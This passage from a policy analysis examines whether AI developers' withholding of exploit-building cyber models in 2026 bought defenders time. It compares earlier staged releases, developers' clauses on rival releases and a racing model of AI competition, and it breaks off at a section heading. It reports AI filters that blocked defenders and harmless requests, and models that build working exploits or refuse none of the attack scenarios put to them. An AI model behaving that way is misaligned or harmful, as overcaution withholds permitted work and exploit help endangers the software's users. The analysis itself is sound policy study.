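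The weak point in his original argument is that it treats a quiet September as evidence that April's warnings were exaggerated. We would also expect a quiet September if defenders had used the head start well. Firefox had 271 fewer flaws by then, and Glasswing's other partners had been repairing their products for months. A month is also a short time for criminals to organise around a new tool, and states have no reason to announce that they are using one.

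For open-source software, though, the argument is stronger than it first appears. By the end of August, maintainers had repaired at most 421 of the flaws Anthropic found, so most of that software was about as vulnerable as it had been in April. A comparable model then became freely available, and no collapse followed in the next two months. Anyone who says the delay averted a disaster there has to explain why so few repairs were enough. For browsers and operating systems, where partners had far more people to make repairs, what happened in September is a poor guide to what would have happened in April.

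Defenders using closed models found the PHP flaws, so Black October doesn't settle the dispute. It is better evidence for Lambert's later view, that AI will make software security expensive and turbulent for a while, than for any claim about open weights.

### What would show that the delay prevented harm?

The most direct test would be to give GLM-5.3 the versions of Firefox, Windows and other major programs that people were using in April, and count how many of the flaws repaired since then it can find and exploit. If it can exploit many of them, withholding Mythos Preview kept attackers from getting a dangerous capability until the repairs were ready. If it can exploit almost none, the repairs did little to protect against GLM-5.3, though they may still have been worthwhile. Anthropic's ledger would help to date the discoveries, and companies such as Wiz could estimate how many machines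 had each repair by 28 August.

The total would have to exclude repairs that would have happened anyway. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The total would also have to exclude repairs of flaws that a weaker public model could have found, since those repairs didn't depend on restricting Mythos Preview.

Evidence from attackers would be better still. Decoy machines like Amazon's could show whether people began to attack these flaws after August and failed against updated systems. It will be harder to prove that the attackers used GLM-5.3, because someone who runs open weights on their own computers leaves no record with a developer. Investigators depend on finding the attackers' servers, as Dream Research did.

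A simpler comparison, between Glasswing partners and organisations that joined late or not at all, would be biased because the first partners were among the best-defended companies in the world and would have suffered fewer breaches in any case. Counts of published flaws are also an unreliable measure. Epoch AI tracks those reported by 21 large organisations and warns that the figures leave out flaws somebody has found but not disclosed. A rise in the count may also mean only that defenders are searching harder.

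At Daniel's rate of 5% to 6%, attackers would eventually have exploited 21 to 25 of the 421 repaired open-source flaws, which gives a rough idea of how much harm there was to prevent. The true number could be higher, because Anthropic gave priority to serious flaws, or lower, because many users had not installed the repairs by the end of August and so gained no protection. The harm also depends heavily on which flaws they were, since one in software as widely used as PHP could matter more than all the others combined.

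## How has voluntary restraint fared when rivals released?

Anthropic was not the first AI developer to hold back a model while others built similar ones. Between 2019 and 2022, developers held back a text generator, two image generators and a chatbot, and each time someone else released a comparable model before the developer had fully opened access to its own. All of the developers eventually opened access, but only Anthropic, which had held back its first chatbot, gave a rival's progress as its reason for doing so.

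### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write realistic paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce things like fake news. It released medium-sized versions in May and August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI staged the release to leave time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

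At first other laboratories followed OpenAI's example. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a similar text generator called Grover.

Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models then trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and put the weights online. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) puts the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. The students reused much of Grover's code, so the Grover team had published much of what someone needed to build a large model even though it held back its own.

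The students argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and it wasn't. They also thought defenders needed large models, which were then the best tools for countering machine-written text. The episode closely resembled the unilateralist's curse, except that the students may have been right. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

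The students' release probably didn't cause OpenAI's. In August, before the students published, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months. In November it said it had kept to that plan, even though others had since released larger models, to give the field a complete test of a staged release. It also cited a survey in which people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). But once the students published, OpenAI's remaining delay could no longer keep a model of that size from anyone.

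### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, and later added about 1,000 people a week. On 23 May, Google announced a competitor, Imagen. Human raters preferred Imagen's pictures, but Google released neither the code nor a public demo (9to5Google (2022)). Google Research cited the risk of misuse and said it would look for a way to allow outside scrutiny without unrestricted access.

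Stability AI, a UK company, had planned its own staged release of Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). On 22 August the company published code and weights that ran on most recent consumer hardware (Open Future, *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license*, 2022). Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". The licence set rules for ethical and legal use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on private computers.

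OpenAI opened DALL-E to everyone on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. It had already begun to widen access before that release. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) records that OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list on 20 July. The September announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), credits better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and doesn't mention rivals. Given the timing, competition may still have brought the date forward.

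Google held out much longer. In November 2022 it let the public try a few narrow features of Imagen, which Creative Bloq called "bizarrely specific". *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI* (Barkley, 2023) announced the model's general availability to cloud customers on 18 July 2023. That was almost 14 months after Google first announced Imagen and almost 11 months after Stable Diffusion's release. An open rival evidently didn't force Google to release quickly. But Google's caution can't have done much to limit fake images after Stable Diffusion's release, because anyone with a good graphics card could make them at home.

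### The first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast that he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely (NDTV). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic's release of Claude is the only one of the older cases in which the developer named a rival as the reason for ending its restraint. "Okay, the arms race has kicked off," Amodei recalled thinking. "So now we can release our model." Anthropic gave this reason at the time, writing in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

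Amodei thinks withholding Claude "probably" gained the world a few months. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, puts about three months between that decision and the launch of ChatGPT. If Claude would have set off the same race, three months is roughly the most the decision can have gained, though the figure would be larger if Claude would have launched in the spring. The gain could also be smaller, because Amodei said a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were, and they didn't need a public Claude to start racing in private.

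Amodei believes the delay probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it cost the company billions of dollars, but also reports that it gave Amodei credibility with people who worry about AI safety. Anthropic's reluctance to go first lasted less than two years. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time.

The reasoning behind the first Claude's release doesn't fully apply to cyber models. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once someone else had started one. But a second model that builds exploits can still do harm after the first is out, for example if its filters are weaker or it is better at some attacks.

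### Who followed Anthropic in 2026?

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and limited it to vetted security professionals. The software developer Simon Willison called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" (Willison 2026). The timing alone does not show that OpenAI restricted its model because Anthropic had.

OpenAI had very likely decided to restrict its model before Anthropic's announcement, though Anthropic's example may have affected how OpenAI presented the restriction. OpenAI had started its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies. OpenAI's own explanation, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), was that it was preparing for more capable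 models of its own over the next few months.

The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public. OpenAI restricted a version of GPT-5.4, a weaker model, that it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks, such as analysing a finished program without its source code. OpenAI started with a few hundred users and planned to expand to thousands, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. OpenAI objected to that kind of selection, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (The Standard). It preferred automated checks, including a photo of a government identity card, that could admit far more people.

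OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and two weeks later it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). Customers could buy a general model with filters, while vetted defenders could apply for one that refused less. In June Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement, releasing Fable 5 with strict filters and giving Mythos 5 to selected defenders. It had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards, so the June release wasn't simply a retreat under pressure from OpenAI.

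Google joined them by November. It had previously emphasised a small, cheap model for scanning large programs repeatedly, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Its Fairwind programme then began offering vetted defenders Google's leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual cyber filters.

Vetted access became common among the leading American companies, but the stricter practice of keeping a leading model from the public altogether did not. Anthropic itself kept to the stricter practice for only nine weeks before it offered Fable 5 to the public. How much time defenders had to prepare then depended on the filters on these public models.

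Pressure to loosen the restrictions also came from the people they were supposed to help. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its investigation (Axios). When a company's filters block defenders in an emergency, those defenders have a good reason to use a less cautious competitor.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, followed the American example. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August while it tested the model with selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but it had become much better at building exploits than the company intended.

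Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It sold access to the model through its own servers from the start, with subscriptions from $18 a month. Attackers who could get past the safeguards on the hosted version could therefore use it up to two weeks before the weights came out, which ended defenders' head start against them.

Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while people were still waiting for those of the full model. Flash had built a cheap Chrome exploit in Anthropic's test. It came with an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and, unlike Stable Diffusion's licence, sets no rules about misuse. Z.ai had used the same licence for GLM-5.2 but had not announced one for the full GLM-5.3 at launch.

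The length of the wait is uncertain. noze says the full weights were published on 25 August, which would make the wait 11 days, but other accounts give 28 August.

Two weeks was too short for many repairs, since maintainers had needed about that long to fix each serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Unless Z.ai had reported most of its findings well before August, many of those flaws were probably still unfixed when the model became available for anyone to download. The extra safety work didn't achieve much either, because the published model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

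Z.ai ended this restraint on a date it had set in advance, not in response to a rival's release. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after that, but said publication would help defenders, who needed "an open shield". Its decision to wait suggests that the idea of giving defenders early access had reached at least one Chinese open-weight developer. Z.ai has not said publicly whether the idea came from Anthropic, its own tests or concern about how governments would react.

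OpenAI kept restricting its own models after GLM-5.3 was released. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers. By November it was letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work.

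On 5 November, more than two months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a handful of approved customers. Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a similar study in July with GPT-5.6, which had already beaten Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. OpenAI was therefore withholding a more capable model than the one attackers could download, so its caution still served a purpose. OpenAI planned to extend access to all customers in the top tier of its vetting programme within weeks.

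### Caution, publicity or scarce computers?

Some observers doubt that safety is the real reason for withholding models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, grants that Anthropic's caution may be justified but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. The article compares Mythos Preview with GPT-2, which OpenAI also promoted as dangerous while withholding it. For the first time, Anthropic published a 244-page account of a model that hardly anyone could use. The article argues that the company had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of the competition, and could build interest before a commercial launch.

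The comparison with GPT-2 is fair on publicity but weaker on danger. OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse convincing text, and after nine months it had seen no strong evidence that they had. The British and American government institutes later measured much of what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos Preview, and other companies' models later did similar things. These tests show that the threat was real, but they don't settle Anthropic's motives, because a company can exploit a real danger for publicity.

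If Anthropic held back because it had little to lose, its restraint should end once a rival catches up. The release of Fable 5 in June didn't test this well, because GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview on some tasks but no public model had matched it at browser exploits. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 filters that blocked many harmless requests, which would be odd if it had only been waiting to sell as much as possible.

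A stronger commercial argument about vetted access is that a restricted cyber model is also a product for customers with large budgets. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's effort to sell security products to businesses, for which it had hired a chief revenue officer from the cybersecurity industry. The research firm Gartner expected companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

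Selling a model only to approved customers brings in money while keeping most attackers out. That combination probably helps explain why this form of restraint spread, and the revenue may make it last longer. By contrast, Anthropic earned nothing directly from holding back the first Claude, and it released the model within months of ChatGPT's launch. The risk of selling access is that a company admits more customers than its safety case supports, because each one pays.

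A shortage of chips could also make a company look cautious. If Anthropic didn't have enough to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, it gave up little by withholding the model, and safety was a convenient explanation. The model's high price is only weak evidence of a shortage, because a price reflects what customers will pay as well as how many chips a model needs. Anthropic charged partners who had used up their free credits $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, while Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3.

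Companies short of chips usually have simpler options, such as raising prices or starting a waiting list. OpenAI did both for DALL-E 2, so a shortage plausibly explains part of that case. Anthropic instead picked organisations that maintain important software and gave them free credits. Nine weeks later it was serving Fable 5 to the general public. A chip shortage could have affected the timing in April, if Anthropic obtained more chips during those nine weeks or made the newer model cheaper to run, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave access to those organisations.

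A company's reason for withholding a model helps predict when it will release it. If the company is waiting for chips, it will release the model when they arrive, whether or not anyone has installed the security patches.

### Did rivals' releases cause the others?

AI companies release models so often that almost any release comes soon after someone else's. If two companies independently pick random release dates within the same six months, each has a 50% chance of releasing after the other. So the order of releases alone is weak evidence that one company reacted to the other.

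Plans made before a rival's release are better evidence of whether the rival caused a developer's decision. OpenAI had such plans for GPT-2 and was already widening access to DALL-E 2, and Z.ai announced its release date when it announced the model. These plans make it unlikely that a rival was the only cause, but competition may still have sped up the releases. Companies' own explanations are less reliable, because companies are more comfortable crediting better filters than admitting to commercial pressure. Anthropic's explanation for releasing Claude deserves more weight because the company gave the same one in 2023 and again years later, but it is still a flattering account, since in it someone else started the race.

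There are too few cases to estimate how often a rival's release ends restraint. A rival's release was the stated reason for ending restraint in one of the four older cases. Even if those cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. They are not independent, because OpenAI accounts for two of them, and Amodei co-authored the GPT-2 paper before he led Anthropic through its decisions on Claude and Mythos Preview. The sample also leaves out any model that a company withheld without telling anyone.

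Still, Google's 11 months are enough to disprove the claim that an open rival always ends a developer's restraint quickly, and the students' version of GPT-2 shows that one small team can undo the restraint of most laboratories. The restrictions on the newest cyber models remained in force in early November 2026, so it is too early to say how they will end.

| Withheld | How long | What others did | What ended it | Did the developer cite competition? |
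|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, larger versions | 9 months | Several laboratories held back too; two students published a copy | OpenAI's planned schedule | No |
| DALL-E 2, open sign-up | Nearly 6 months | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion | Better safeguards, according to OpenAI | No |
| Imagen | Almost 14 months | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion | Launch for cloud customers | Not as far as is known |
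| First Claude | From 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Rivals' progress | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Newer version after 3 weeks, also restricted | Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview | No general release known | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon without cyber filters | Still restricted in November | OpenAI and Anthropic also vetted users | Not ended | – |
| GLM-5.3, weights only | 11 to 14 days | American companies vetted users of their strongest cyber models | Date set in advance | No |
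| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | Since September | Z.ai had just published GLM-5.3 | Not ended, but more testers admitted | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Since 5 November | GLM-5.3 was free to download | Not ended; wider vetted access planned | – |

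## What do developers' policies say about a rival that releases first?

Under its policy, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay its most advanced models only in certain circumstances, and one careless competitor at its level can end those circumstances. As of late November 2026, neither company appears to have publicly justified loosening its restrictions by citing a rival's release.

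### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do before it releases a model that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice, and it then needs strong safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and it then needs strong safeguards during development too.

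If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

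GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate because it builds browser exploits, so it may well count as High, and anyone can download it to check how little its safeguards do. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would hardly constrain the company here, because almost any filter would protect better than GLM-5.3's safeguards.

The condition about overall risk is more demanding. OpenAI could argue that its models add little risk by helping with exploits that GLM-5.3 would build anyway, but it could not argue this about attacks that only its models can carry out. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, and there is no good evidence that GLM-5.3 has reached that level.

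The clause is also broad, because the framework treats cybersecurity as a single area. If OpenAI relaxed its filters on all cyber work because a rival had caught up on exploits, defenders would lose their head start on long attacks as well. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, advises on whether each model's safeguards are sufficient and considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". A rival's poorly protected model raises that baseline, which could make the same safeguards look sufficient. OpenAI has promised to announce a change in its requirements, but it isn't clear that the company would have to announce this kind of judgement.

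### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would need. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

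Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) comes close to the claim about the least cautious developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

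The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not. Its remaining promises to delay depend on who else has a "highly capable" model.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
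| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor at about the same level has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

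The last row follows from the other three. The promise to match competitors' caution applies only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, is careful. One careless company in that group therefore cancels the promise, but a careless developer far behind does not affect it. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

None of this applies directly to a model like Mythos Preview. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. The July policy also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI systems that might sabotage their operators, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's list of changes since February doesn't include removing one.

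The policy therefore probably did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3's release did not formally change Anthropic's obligations for Mythos Preview. Version 3.1 of the policy took effect five days before the company announced Mythos Preview, and in it Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. OpenAI's clause is stricter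 in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic could always revise the old policy, so its pledge was less firm than it looked, and a conditional promise may describe more honestly what the company will do. But the old pledge made backing out embarrassing, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic go ahead alongside a careless competitor without breaking any promise.

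### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's condition was broader, because a rival could meet it without releasing anything, just by failing to adopt similar safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and argued that they would protect society only if other relevant developers adopted similar ones. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether they did.

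Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, defined a model's danger by whether it would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe. Once a rival's public model could do the same, Meta's model might no longer meet that definition.

OpenAI and Anthropic set some of their thresholds against a fixed date, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make a model less dangerous by these standards. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons of this kind uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A rival's release may still affect what either company decides to do about a dangerous model.

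### How one release could loosen several companies' restrictions

If C publishes a model with no effective safeguards, and A and B both have clauses like OpenAI's, those clauses allow both to lower their safeguards almost to C's level. If C's model is open-weight, A and B can keep their promise to stay more protective than C with almost no safeguards.

Each company might also correctly judge that its own change adds little risk, even if the changes together add a lot. Suppose C's release leads to 1,000 successful attacks a month, and each company considers any increase below 5% too small to matter. If five companies loosen their filters in turn, and each adds 4% to the number of attacks at the time, the total reaches about 1,217 a month, a 22% increase. The later companies also start from a higher baseline, so the same number of extra attacks is a smaller percentage increase. To avoid this,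 a company would have to consider everyone's likely changes together, but it rarely knows what its competitors are planning.

A rival's release would not by itself cancel OpenAI's legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, standards, and could relax any that go beyond the law after a rival's release.

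### Has a developer used such a clause?

If OpenAI had invoked its clause on rivals, it should have said so publicly, and it does not appear to have. It has mostly tightened its safeguards since the summer. On 18 August, four days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and described stronger monitoring and isolation of its models (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). The post does not mention the clause.

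OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 framework when it rated Astra in September. Later that month, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. It does not seem to have published a replacement by late November, so the clause probably still applies as written. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and accepting slower releases.

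Anthropic slowed down too, delaying the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Both companies became more cautious even though GLM-5.3 was freely available. But they were more worried about their own newer models, so these months are a poor test of what they would do if a rival released an equally strong one.

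OpenAI might also struggle to meet its own condition of rigorous confirmation. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it chose to pause in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Open-weight models are easy to test, but a rival that keeps its model on its own servers can hide what the model can do and how well its filters work.

### The case for and against depending on rivals

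The best argument for these clauses is that restraint by a single developer can be expensive and achieve nothing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. On 30 November it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). A company that keeps taking such precautions may lose customers to a less careful one, along with some of its influence over regulation and industry practice. Once attackers have a comparable model, strict filters may mainly hinder defenders, as they did Hugging Face in July.

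This argument is more convincing for a pause in training than for restrictions on a finished cyber model. A company that stops training may fall behind for good, but one that blocks its model from building exploits can still sell the model for other uses and continue its research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can also offer vetted access to any security customers it loses.

A conditional promise might also discourage carelessness. If C knows that A will respond by loosening its restrictions, C can expect less advantage from releasing first. This works only if C cares more about that advantage than about the early sales, publicity or open access that a release brings. It also depends on C believing that A will respond quickly.

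The argument against the clauses is that they let a company loosen its restrictions because a rival has been lax. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's version when it was new. The company that wants to release decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own change would matter, and it has a financial reason to decide in its own favour. Its competitors may also come to expect it to loosen its restrictions. Someone at B who wants to release early can then argue that A will soon do so anyway.

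### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how competition reduces caution. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

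A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely. The number $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The runner-up will cut its safety if $s$ is greater than $\Delta / e$, so the most caution the leader can afford is

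$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The leading team can take every precaution if its lead is big enough, but almost none if it is barely ahead. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$, so adding competitors makes the leader less careful even if they never win. The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
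|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leader that sees a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether a cut would change the result, so it has less reason to make one. With two teams and full knowledge, lowering enmity ($e$) to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. With no knowledge, the risk falls to zero. The exact percentages mean little outside the model because nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies.

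The link between caution and the size of the lead fits AI developers fairly well. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model until it no longer has a significant lead is nearly the same rule. The effect of extra competitors also seems plausible for releases, since each added competitor makes it more likely that someone is close behind the leader.

In the model, companies are less careful when they know how close their rivals are, which they can learn from public tests by AISI and CAISI. This result is harder to apply to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. If it knows too little about them, neither promise applies, so ignorance could lead to less caution, the opposite of what happens in the model.

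Other assumptions don't fit the release of a finished model. The developer already has the capability, so it would lose revenue by withholding the model, but not the race to build it. Several companies can also sell similar models at once, and the first company's caution doesn't protect anyone from a similar model that a careless company builds later.

The model also makes a disaster equally bad for every team. Most of the damage from cyberattacks falls on hospitals, businesses and other outsiders, so a developer may have less reason to be careful than the model implies. Reputation and legal liability would partly offset that difference.

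Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety once. In practice, a developer with a guarded release can loosen its filters when a rival publishes a comparable AI model and tighten them again if attacks increase. If it responds by publishing its own weights instead, it can't take them back.

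## Can companies agree to hold back together?

Companies under one government could agree to hold back dangerous models, but by early December 2026 the leading American developers had not announced any agreement on when to release them. Their promises so far cover outside evaluators and internal controls. An agreement to delay products might also break competition law. Such an agreement would give defenders more time only if it bound the companies that would otherwise release first, and those don't always include the least cautious company.

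### What they could agree on

The most direct measure is a minimum period of vetted access, in which each member gives its new model to selected defenders for, say, six months before offering it to the public. The earliest release ends the head start, so the agreement extends it only if the company that would have released first joins. In the earlier example, where C would release at month 5.5 and B at month 8, a six-month minimum would change only C's plans and give defenders 2.5 more months. If C refused to sign, defenders would gain nothing, because A and B already planned to hold their models back for at least six months.

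A breach of the agreement would be easy to notice, since nobody can offer a model to the public in secret. But a company could get around the rule by vetting customers so loosely that attackers gain access, so the agreement would also need a standard for vetting.

Members would need a common capability threshold to decide which models the rule covers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate. Such a model would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer went further. Which models are covered depends heavily on the task used to set the threshold. In May, a threshold based on complete browser exploits would have covered Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, while one based on capture-the-flag puzzles would have treated the two alike. Every developer likely to release early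 has to accept the same threshold. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but by then a release that breaks the agreement has already ended the defenders' head start.

Shared outside testing could catch the breach earlier, though it would not by itself give defenders more time to prepare. The same testers would examine every member's models before release, so no company would decide alone whether its model had crossed the threshold. Every member with a model near the threshold would have to take part. Testers would notice at once if a company refused them access, but they might not notice if it gave them a weaker version than the one it planned to sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes solving this by placing evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

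Companies could also promise to give notice before they release a model. With a month's warning, defenders would know which repairs to finish first, and even one company's notice would be useful. Notice would lengthen defenders' head start only if it made the first company to release wait longer than it had planned. If a company broke this promise, it would be obvious on the day of release. A rival that learned the date might rush to release just before it, so companies should give notice to a government agency or to defenders bound to secrecy, not to each other.

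### What companies have promised so far

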